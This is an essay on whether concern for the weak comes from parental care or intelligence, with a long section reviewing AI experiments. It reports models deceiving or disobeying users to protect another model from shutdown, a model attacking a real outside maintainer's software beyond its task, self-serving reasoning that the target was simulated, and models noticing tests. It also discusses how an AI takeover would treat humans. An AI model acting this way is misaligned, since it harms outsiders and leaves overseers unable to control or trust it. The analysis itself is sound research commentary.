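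In most theories of helping, a recipient's weakness removes a reason to help, but in Preston's it is one of the triggers. This fits the experiments in which people offered more money to a recipient with no power than to one with a little. The idea that weakness can trigger help is also why proposals to give AI something like maternal instincts start from the example of a mother and her baby.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described the visual cues that prompt care of the young in 1943: a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, round cheeks, short limbs and clumsy movements. In 2009, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to strengthen or weaken these features. Adults found the babies with stronger features cuter and felt more inclined to look after them.

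The evidence on distress calls is more relevant to whales and seals. For *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species* (2014), Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede played recorded cries to wild deer. Mothers approached a loudspeaker playing the cries of infant seals, marmots, cats, bats and humans if the pitch was within the range of a fawn's cry, either naturally or because the experimenters had shifted it. They did not approach for control sounds with the same pitch but a different structure. Prairie deer have no history with seals and nothing to gain from them. The experiment shows how easily the cries of one mammal's young can set off another mammal's parental response, although approaching a loudspeaker is not a rescue.

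### Fifteen primates and a tray of food

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, compared several explanations by giving the same task to 24 groups from 15 primate species. They placed a treat on a board outside the animals' cage. Pulling a handle brought the treat within reach of the others, but the puller couldn't take it because the treat was too far from the handle and the board slid away when the puller let go. The animals first learned to use the handle to feed themselves, then had five test sessions of 70 trials each, alternating with sessions with no treat. The main score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached another animal, counting only pullers that pulled significantly more often when there was food to give. Groups that kept giving were also tested with a grid blocking the food, to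 check that they weren't pulling simply because they could see food.

Golden-headed lion tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, delivered food in almost 99% of trials in their last test session. Lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none in their last two sessions.

Burkart and colleagues then asked which trait of a species best predicted its score. They compared statistical models by AICc, a measure that improves when a model makes the observed results more probable and worsens as the model gets more complicated. The best predictor was allomaternal care, meaning care of infants by anyone other than the mother. This is how far the others fell behind it:

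| Predictor | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

When two models are equally complicated, a gap of Δ means the results are *e*^(Δ/2) times as probable under the better one. For brain size, with humans excluded, that is *e*^9.95, or about 21,000. Species with larger brains also tended to help slightly less, contrary to the by-product hypothesis.

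The humans were three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven. They came within one standard deviation of the line predicted from the other primates, so Burkart and colleagues see no need for a special explanation of human generosity. They suggest that our ancestors began to share childcare, became readier to give without being asked, and later extended this readiness to everyone in their group. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has made a similar case. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that people other than the mother provide about half of childcare after early infancy, averaged across many cultures, whereas in other apes the mother does nearly all of it.

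### How much the comparison can bear

The figure of 21,000 is only as reliable as the scores behind it, and 11 of the 15 species were represented by a single group. Japanese macaques, for instance, scored zero, but Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues (2023), in *Prosociality in a despotic society*, got a different result when they gave the same kind of test to a semi-free-ranging troop of more than 170, of which 25 took part. Even counting only the nine animals that appeared to be giving food on purpose, food reached another macaque in 69% of trials. Only three of the nine passed both control tests, so the exact figure is debatable. But these macaques are not cooperative breeders, and they are known for their strict hierarchies.

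Chimpanzee groups differ too. *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment at a Zambian sanctuary in which pressing a button released fruit juice from a fountain about five metres away. Chimpanzees pressed it more when others could drink the juice than when nobody could, and how often they did so varied considerably among three neighbouring groups. The chimpanzee that pressed the button went to the fountain after about a third of the presses, perhaps hoping for juice, but the differences remained when the researchers excluded those presses. Because neighbouring groups can differ this much, a single group is a poor guide to the species.

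The number of independent cases is smaller still. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that humans and the callitrichids, the family of marmosets and tamarins, are the only primates in which helpers as well as parents provide much of the infants' food. The most generous species in the comparison may therefore have inherited much of their behaviour, along with other traits, from one common ancestor. Statistical corrections for shared ancestry help, but they can't increase the number of independent cases.

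Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, object that allomaternal care includes care by fathers, which is parental care, not cooperative breeding. This matters for Burkart's theory of human evolution, but much less for spillover, which could start from a father's care as well as a helper's. Their other main objection, that adult callitrichids in the wild rarely or never give food to other adults, is more serious. The adults give food mostly to the young, often by tolerating theft, and they frequently resist. If so, the experiment may have prompted a behaviour that adults rarely show towards one another in the wild.

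This is compatible with spillover, which predicts that a response meant for infants will also turn up where it serves no purpose. The monkeys do seem to feed infants deliberately. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes adults that hold out food, call the young and wait for them to take it, and Kopp and colleagues mention unpublished data in which adult marmosets offered infants food more often when the food was hard for the infants to reach. The experiment may have recorded this habit spilling over to adults.

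Cooperative breeding evolved separately in birds, so they provide independent cases. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the test for eight species of the crow family. Cooperative breeders delivered more food overall, but the effect came from the females. Males delivered more if their species nested in colonies. When the researchers left out the jackdaws, the overall result was no longer reliable. Ravens, which are known for their intelligence, delivered food in 21% of trials. One group of New Caledonian crows, which make their own tools, delivered food in 70% of trials and the other group in none, though the groups had only three and two birds.

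Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, tested one group each of four parrot species:

| Species | Breeds cooperatively | Food delivered | Repeat, 2 to 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclectus parrot | yes | 98% | 100% |
| Blue-headed macaw | no | 94% | not tested |
| Galah | no | 78% | 47% |
| African grey parrot | no | 25% | 83% |

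The cooperative breeder scored highest, but only narrowly. African greys are usually considered the most intelligent of the four species, so their first score seems to count against the by-product hypothesis. But the same birds more than tripled that score after a break, a larger change than most of the differences between species. Neither bird study included brain size as a predictor.

Unprompted giving clearly doesn't increase with brain size in any simple way. A marmoset's brain weighs about eight grams and a bonobo's more than 300, yet marmosets readily feed their companions, while *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports no such generosity in two tests, including this one. The evidence that shared care of the young produces unprompted giving is suggestive, but it rests on few independent cases and unstable scores.

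Even if this result were secure, it would be limited evidence about whales protecting seals, because the animals in these tests were feeding companions that weren't in trouble. Burkart and colleagues distinguish unprompted giving from help in response to need, which they accept other great apes may also provide. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* mentions a test in which only orangutans, whose mothers raise their young almost alone, handed tools to distressed partners. Humpback mothers also raise their calves without help. If humpbacks protect seals out of concern, ordinary maternal care must be enough to produce that concern, as Preston's account implies. Burkart's comparison can't test this, because every primate species in it has maternal care.

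Ayala claims that morality appears only above a threshold of intelligence, so a comparison of monkeys, lemurs and apes is weak evidence against him. Humans are the only species known to be above that threshold, and they also share the care of their young. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, think that big brains, helpless babies and shared childcare reinforced one another as humans evolved. If so, comparing species will never fully separate their effects, though comparing people with one another might.

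### Understanding without caring

People with strong psychopathic traits tend to be callous, manipulative and largely without remorse, but they mostly understand other people's suffering no less than anyone else does. This suggests that understanding suffering isn't enough to make someone care about it. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues gave prisoners stories in which characters lie, joke or bluff, and asked why the characters said what they did. The psychopathic prisoners answered as well as the others. A year later the same laboratory measured how much prisoners' skin sweated, a sign of emotional arousal, as they looked at photographs. The 18 psychopathic men reacted less than 18 others to people in distress, but just as much to threatening pictures, so they weren't generally unemotional.

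Alice Jones and colleagues found the same split in boys, and also its reverse, in *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010). Boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about the victims of aggression. Autistic boys had more difficulty working out what people were thinking but cared about victims as much as other boys did. Since either ability can be weak while the other is intact, the two probably depend on partly different processes.

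Psychopathic offenders also seem able to make moral judgments. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners which of a list of acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they answered. Such an offender can foresee the harm, judge it to be wrong and choose to act differently, so he has everything on Ayala's list.

Lindsey Drayton and colleagues reported in 2018 that psychopathic offenders could take another person's perspective when a task required it, but did so less automatically than others. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned psychopathic offenders' brains while they watched films of one hand caressing or hurting another. Regions involved in feeling touch and pain responded less than they did in other men, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what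 the people in the films felt. Perhaps these men can share other people's feelings but usually don't, and their indifference comes partly from what they pay attention to.

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett makes a more basic objection in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She points out that psychopathic people often wreck their own lives as well as other people's, and argues that they lack a proper grasp of reasons, including reasons to look after their own future. Many autistic people find others hard to read and yet are highly conscientious, which she takes as a sign that respect for reasons can itself move people to act morally. If she is right, psychopathy is not a counterexample to the power of reason, because psychopathic people's reasoning is faulty too.

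Part of Kennett's case is weaker now, because the autistic boys in Jones's study did care about victims, and that concern could explain conscientiousness just as well as respect for reasons does. Some people are also callous without being reckless, and the standard clinical checklist scores the two traits separately. The best test of her argument would be to study people who plan their own lives carefully but feel nothing for anyone else. If more than a few such people exist, reasoning well about one's own interests does not lead to concern for others.

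General intelligence does not seem to matter much for helping. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples in 2013 and found no consistent relation between intelligence and psychopathic traits. This is fairly direct evidence against the by-product hypothesis in humans, the one species past Ayala's threshold, though it covers only the ordinary range of human intelligence.

Psychopathy shows that people can be intelligent without being concerned for others, but not that concern comes from care of the young. Some evidence for that link comes from unusually altruistic people. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was larger than in a comparison group and responded more to frightened faces, whereas studies of psychopathic people have often found the reverse. Marsh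 connects sensitivity to frightened faces with parental care because such faces, with their wide eyes and raised brows, look rather like a baby's. The idea is attractive, but scans of 19 people can't show what a brain response evolved for.

### Whether reason can widen a concern it did not create

The biologist Jerry Coyne says in *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that costly human altruism towards non-relatives comes either from Singer's expanding circle or from the "hijacking" of behaviour that evolved to help kin. The two explanations work better together, since care of the young could supply the concern and reason could then extend it to creatures that don't look or sound like babies.

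The agent described earlier pays *c* to spare others a harm *h* when *wh* > *c*. Reasoning can correct the agent's estimate of *h*, for instance by showing that a fish feels more than the agent had supposed. It can also show that pigs and dogs suffer alike, which raises the question of why *w* is larger for dogs. But if *w* is zero for everybody, *wh* is zero however large *h* is. An agent that is equally indifferent to everyone is consistent, so Singer's escalator has no existing concern to extend to others.

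Some philosophers would reject that last step. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel compares concern for others with prudence. I can have a reason to save for my old age, even if I have no desire for a pension now, because I recognise that the old man will be me. Similarly, he argues, I have a reason to relieve another person's pain once I recognise that he is as real as I am. If this is right, understanding does supply a motive. But natural selection favoured concern for our own future, not for the future of strangers outside our kin and group. Someone could accept that a stranger is real and still feel no urge to help, as some psychopathic people apparently do. Nagel can say that such a person is irrational, but that judgement wouldn't give him the missing motivation.

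Singer helped produce the best evidence that argument can widen concern. With Eric Schwitzgebel and Bradford Cokelet, he assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). Campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them show that the share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the rest. An optional video might have influenced students through their feelings rather than through argument. In a follow-up study, half of the students watched footage of factory farms in addition to reading and discussing an argument for vegetarianism. The footage made no detectable difference to their opinions, although they may already have known what such farms look like.

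A fall of seven percentage points is modest, and the receipts don't show how long it lasted. But it is a change in how people treat animals that can't repay them, and it happened without an infant's cry to prompt it. It also fits the idea that reasoning acts on concern people already have, since most students presumably disliked cruelty to animals before the class began.

Reason can also narrow concern. American adults were far more willing than young children to save one person over many dogs, though they had presumably done more reasoning. People who want to eat an animal find arguments that it has less of a mind. Whether reasoning widens or narrows concern seems to depend on what the reasoner already wants and whom he has to convince. Singer's escalator metaphor makes the widening sound too automatic, since people can reason their way to wider concern but often don't.

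The evidence supports some parts of the combined view better than others. There is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce concern, at least in primates and in people of ordinary intelligence, and fair evidence that reasoning can extend concern once people have some. The evidence is weakest for the claim that concern must originate in care of the young, because friendship, tolerance and dependence on a group are also plausible sources, and most of the generous species have several of these at once. An intelligent animal that never raises its young would make a better test. Octopuses come close, because they solve problems well and live mostly alone, and a mother guards her eggs but usually dies around the time they hatch.

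## Tests of how AI systems treat weaker parties

Language models, like octopuses, solve problems well and don't raise young, but they can't cleanly test whether intelligence alone leads to kindness, because their training gives them two other sources of kind answers. They first learn to predict text, nearly all of it by people who grew up in somebody's care and who wrote a great deal about compassion. Their developers then train them further to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless.

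A kind answer is therefore hard to interpret. The model may be imitating what a decent person would write, or giving answers like those its developers rewarded. It may also have a stable disposition to favour the weak, which imitation or training could have produced, much as natural selection can produce parents who care about their young. Tests can't easily show where the kindness came from, but they can show how stable it is. Imitated kindness should change when the wording suggests a different character. Kindness learned through rewards should be most reliable in situations like those in training, such as a direct question from a user. A stable disposition should persist when the wording and setting change, and still affect what the model does when kindness conflicts with its task.

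### Dividing money with someone who has no say

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models from four companies play the giver in the dictator game 100 times each. They compared models that answer at once with models that first write out their reasoning:

| Company | Share given without reasoning | Share given with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 50% | 42% |
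| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking) | 41% | 32% |

Even the least generous model tested gave about as much as people do on average. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of its trials, far more consistently than any group of people. Its reasoning counterpart, o1, gave nothing in 16% of its trials.

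In another game, where players can contribute to a common fund or keep their money, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its own self-interest. Economics textbooks treat these games as exercises in which a selfish player's best move is to keep the money. A reasoning model may therefore have switched from imitating a polite person to solving the exercise, rather than become more selfish.

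The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it tested the same model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model gave less in the dictator game but still cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other. So reasoning doesn't always end cooperation, at least in these models, which are now several generations old.

The models also gave up nothing by being generous, because the money was imaginary. They were in much the same position as the toddlers who handed a dog a treat they had no use for. An agent that gives the weak any weight will help them when it loses nothing by helping, so the dictator game can't measure how much weight a model gives them.

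Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of the giving inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The model gave away 46.4% by default, 49.1% when the prompt described the giver as generous, and 22.1% when it described the giver as selfish. A single word in the prompt cut the amount by more than half, as one would expect if the model were imitating the giver described.

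The researchers then used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, and picked the 2,048 that differed most between the generous and selfish versions. Some of these features are most active during tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Setting those features to their values in the selfish version made the generous version give 10.3 percentage points less. Doing the same to features linked to quick associations and emotional judgements reduced giving by only 1.0 point.

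Pushing the model's activity in the generous direction also changed its choices in other games. As an investor deciding how much money to entrust to another player, it handed over 43.2% of the money instead of 16.4%. Pushing the other way reduced this to 2.8%. Its answers to arithmetic puzzles hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model has something more general than a learned reply to the dictator game. Zhang and colleagues point out that generous choices alone could not have shown this.

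The general mechanism may not be concern for the recipient, though. Features associated with words like "equal", "split" and "zero" had a large effect on giving, while those associated with emotional words had little effect. That looks more like a rule about fair shares than pity, although word lists are a crude guide to what a feature does.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a result that looks more like emotion. Reasoning models gave away more of pots of $5 to $15 when researchers had induced sadness in them, and sadness shifts people's giving in the same direction. Models without reasoning were less consistent. But psychologists published work on sadness and giving long before these models were trained, so a model could produce the effect by continuing a familiar story about a sad person. The same problem would arise in a test of whether models, like people, offer more to a powerless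 recipient than to one with a little power. A convincing test would need a situation that no psychologist has written about.

### Regard for animals

Animals can't refuse an offer either, and unlike users, they can't complain about a model's bad advice. The organisation Sentient Futures gives a related reason for its benchmark in *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, arguing that other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct a model's blind spots about animal welfare.

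Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the first version of the benchmark, which has 4,350 questions. Its creators took 1,850 from six Reddit communities about animals and made the other 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 question templates, such as what a given animal is "good for". The templates let researchers change the animal and keep the rest of the question the same. Some questions hint at harming the animal, others at its welfare, and others at neither. Three leading language models graded the answers. Using models makes it practical to grade thousands of answers, but the graders were trained on much the same human writing as the models they graded and may share their blind spots.

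The second version is much shorter, with 26 questions and 13 scoring criteria, and tests how models reason about animals. In one question, a user wants advice on a business proposal for a protein bar made from crickets. The user doesn't mention the crickets' welfare, so the model has to raise it. This comes closer to testing a model's disposition than asking it whether insects matter.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) compared models with people on psychologists' questionnaires. Most models scored slightly lower than the average person on the Speciesism Scale, which measures how far someone thinks species alone justifies worse treatment. In a separate test, however, the models often accepted or elaborated on statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to go along with the same statements about cats, dogs or dolphins. More capable models were not clearly better.

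The models expressed slightly less prejudice than people do but still reproduced the human division between pets and food. If they were applying a general concern for creatures that suffer, they should have treated pigs about as well as dogs. Imitation easily explains the division, because people write affectionately about dogs and practically about pigs. Training to be harmless may have reinforced it, if the people who rated answers objected to cruelty to cats but not to questions about battery hens.

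Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* notes that nearly any model's answers will express concern for animals, because that is the expected response, but that its advice may not reflect this concern. Answers to the same question can also vary a good deal. All these benchmarks measure text. A model that recommends larger cages for hens gives up nothing by doing so, and one that helps design a slaughterhouse may only be doing what the user asked.

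### A king among copies of itself

Tests with several models can give one of them an advantage over the rest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) put four copies of the same model in a game with a shared pool of $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, every player can take up to $30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. In one version, all four are equal. In a second, a "boss" chooses after seeing what the other three took, and in a third, a "king" also goes last and may take everything left.

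The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs for each entry:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the pool survived in 90% of runs when the players were equals and 23% when one was king. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others left and ended the game in the first round every time.

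The scoring suggests that much of this apparently ruthless exploitation of the weak was bad planning. A player's score for a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. If all four take $15, each scores 5 + 15 = 20, and the pool refills, so each can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. A king that waits for the other three to take $15 and then takes the remaining $75 scores 25 points and ends the game. A purely selfish king that could plan ahead would wait until the last round to empty the pool.

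The last round is the best test of how the king treats the others, because the king no longer needs the pool. For every $3 it takes, it gains 1 point and loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, a net gain of 0.25. The other three lose 0.75 each, or 2.25 in total. So a king takes the money only if it gives the others' losses less than a ninth of the weight it gives its own gain. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, GPT-4o and o3 took very little as king in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, as a patient selfish king would. But the game's stated aims were to survive and earn as much as possible, so the models may have been following instructions.

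*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a trading game in which a less capable model took advantage of a more capable one. Each player needed the other's help to finish, so the models differed in ability but not in power. In 320 games, GPT-4.1 played either Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about as capable, or the weaker Qwen-3-30B. Without a binding contract, Haiku kept all its promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, while Qwen kept 6%. When Qwen went first, it accepted GPT-4.1's help, finished and stopped cooperating. When the game enforced contracts, GPT-4.1 raised Qwen's score but lowered its own, and their combined score stayed high. GPT-4.1 evidently didn't use its greater ability to exploit Qwen, but that may be because it was cooperative or just because it was poor at bargaining.

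In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), several capable, widely used AI models withheld information from their partners, although they had been told to maximise the whole group's revenue and would have neither gained nor lost by sharing. The models understood the task and did nearly as well as possible when the researchers automated the sharing. Small bonuses for sharing largely solved the problem. A model that gave its partners' interests any weight should not have needed a bonus, so this result counts against the idea that helpfulness towards users automatically extends to other agents.

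In other experiments, reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected another model without being asked, in some cases by deceiving or disobeying their users. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have learned this behavior from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers, may be generally reluctant to harm other agents, or may have something like "AI solidarity".

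A model facing shutdown can do little for its protector, so protecting it may be the closest language models have come to unrewarded help from the strong to the weak. If the first explanation is right, this help is also a kind of spillover, from human stories about people to a program. It isn't very reassuring for people, because the models helped a fellow AI against the wishes of the humans in charge. Concern for the weak can conflict with human interests when humans are not the weak party, or when the model attends to a different weak party.

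### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

The clearest conflict between a model's stated values and its conduct arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model had a practice target, but it also tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The usual safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

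A software maintainer is less helpless than a seal because they can reject or report a suspicious change. But the maintainer was far less skilled at hacking than Mythos 5 and did not know that a contest was under way.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation, adding more and more information that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately about the attack, the model increasingly answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with the most information, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit note not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

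The researchers tested seven models this way, and all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three of them.

So a model can identify a harm correctly and still inflict it, much as psychopathic offenders can judge an act to be wrong and do it anyway. The model's reasoning also resembled that of people who play down the minds of the animals they eat. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, citing evidence that didn't support this, such as a project file that showed only that someone there used an AI assistant. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, and the model reached that conclusion more often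 the longer it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Newer Claude models did much better:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason given for not attacking |
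|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

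The percentages need to be read alongside the last column. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but mostly because it saw no practical way to, and it might behave worse if it were more capable. Opus 5.5 usually stopped for the right reason. But the newer Claude models suspected that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

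Awareness of the simulation may instead have made GPT-6 Astra less careful. In 89% of its runs, it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have concluded that there was nobody to hurt. Even so, the attacks were outside its instructions.

### Helping without human text

Some artificial agents have never learned from human writing, so imitation can't explain their help. They learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring a higher numerical reward. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) rewarded each agent for keeping an internal state, similar to an animal's energy level, within healthy limits. In some versions, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In others, the partner's distress directly worsened the agent's own state.

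*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reports tests of agents in three simple environments. In all three, agents helped only when their partner's distress affected their own state. Neither having needs of their own nor seeing their partner's needs was enough.

The effect of the coupling is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose an agent's reward is

−(own distress + *λ* × partner's distress)

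where *λ* is the strength of the coupling. If helping adds *c* to the agent's distress and takes *h* away from the partner's, the agent does better by helping when *λh* > *c*, so *λ* plays the part of the weight *w*. When *λ* is zero, the agent may know exactly how hungry its partner is and still have no reason to feed it.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tested whether coupling an agent to a partner would lead it to help. The agent plans ahead and judges its plans only by their effect on its own predicted state. In a one-step choice between eating food and passing it on, the agent switched to passing it on when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a longer task, coupled agents fetched food, carried it to their partner and handed it over. They stopped when the experimenter switched off the coupling or scrambled the partner's signal, but not after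 a sham change that left the coupling intact. When the agents used energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue. Sanyal explicitly does not claim that this behavior is empathy or altruism.

The result is in one sense unsurprising, since an agent rewarded only for its own condition has no reason to feed a partner that gives nothing back. But the experiments clearly show that an agent can have information about another's distress without any concern for it, a condition we can only approximate in people by studying psychopathy. They are only weak evidence against the by-product hypothesis, because these agents are far too simple to show what great intelligence might produce.

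They also show a weakness in this way of producing help. A coupled agent helps to improve its own state, which is what sceptics say about rats that free a trapped companion. It might have just as good a reason to block the signal or move out of range, if it could. Yoshida and Man found that agents could learn to infer a partner's internal state from its outward expressions by drawing on how they express their own. This relies on the two having fairly similar bodies. A whale might be able to read a seal's distress this way, but an artificial agent and a human have much less in common.

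### Power that lasts

None of these tests shows how an AI system would behave if it had a real and lasting advantage over the people or animals it dealt with. A model in the dictator game controls imaginary money for the length of one answer, and no king reigns for more than 12 rounds. Mythos 5 could reach real people, which makes the incident better evidence of conduct than any game. But its advantage was in one skill, and the people running the exercise could still turn it off.

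A model that behaves well only while people can correct it may act exactly like a model with a stable concern for the weak until people lose that ability. In the pool game, GPT-4o and o3 stopped showing restraint once they had no further use for the pool. Researchers could simulate a much longer period of power, with weaker parties that can never become useful again, and see whether a model's treatment of them changes. They would also have to keep the model from recognising the simulation, which is becoming harder. In 24% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's output stated that its results were fabricated, compared with 89% for the later GPT-6 Astra. Giving a model real power that nobody could take back would remove the need for a convincing simulation, but people could do nothing if the model then treated them badly.

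## Whether a powerful AI would be slightly kind to humans by default

Nobody can safely test how an AI would use power that people could not take back, so predictions rest on what humans do and on how developers train AI. The best-known exchange on the question took place in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that wanting all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value that an AI would not acquire just by being intelligent.

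Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments. He didn't dispute that narrow claim. He wanted to argue about a different question, "will the AI care so little about humans that it just kills them all?" An AI could avoid that with only slight kindness, which means giving a small share of one's resources to helping existing weak agents get what they want. Slight kindness does not require big sacrifices. His argument runs roughly as follows:

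1. Humans collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weak agents want, although those agents can do nothing in return.
2. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and nobody has given a good reason to think they are unusually kind for such minds.
3. Training could give an AI slight kindness about as easily as evolution gave it to humans.
4. Sparing humans would cost a powerful AI so little that even a tiny preference could settle the matter.
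5. An AI that wanted to help people would notice that they don't want to die.

In the same comment, Christiano still said that people should strongly avoid an AI takeover. He put the chance that one would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought that allowing one would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake even if it didn't lead to billions of deaths. His disagreement with Soares is about what would happen to people after they lost control.

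### What sparing humans would cost

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) lists reasons why a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy. It could surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a rival AI.

Christiano answered that these gains amount to between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's spread into space by about a month. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe makes about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies unreachable each year. A month's delay would then lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

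Sunlight is another possible cost. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, also notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone. An AI that controlled only our Sun could therefore do the following:

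| Share of the Sun's output given to humans | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| One millionth | Sunlight for about 2,200 Earths |
| One billionth | Sunlight for about two Earths |
| One trillionth | Enough energy for everyone's body 480 times over, but only 1/450 of the Earth's sunlight |

So the size of the share matters. Unless the AI controlled hundreds of stars, a trillionth would let it keep people alive only by moving them into an artificial habitat or storing their minds. Christiano drew a similar distinction, saying that at a billionth he didn't think humans had to die at all.

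Yudkowsky uses the same figure to argue that an AI won't spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Commenters objected that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, and that billions of people might ask him for $77 while there is only one Earth. But Yudkowsky claims only that someone who doesn't want a thing won't give up even a little for it. Christiano can accept that, because his argument depends on the AI having at least a slight preference for our survival.

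### A fluke of evolution or a common outcome

Soares doubted that even humans are "micro-pseudokind", his word for giving a millionth of one's resources to what weak agents want. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Another commenter loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without any chickens.

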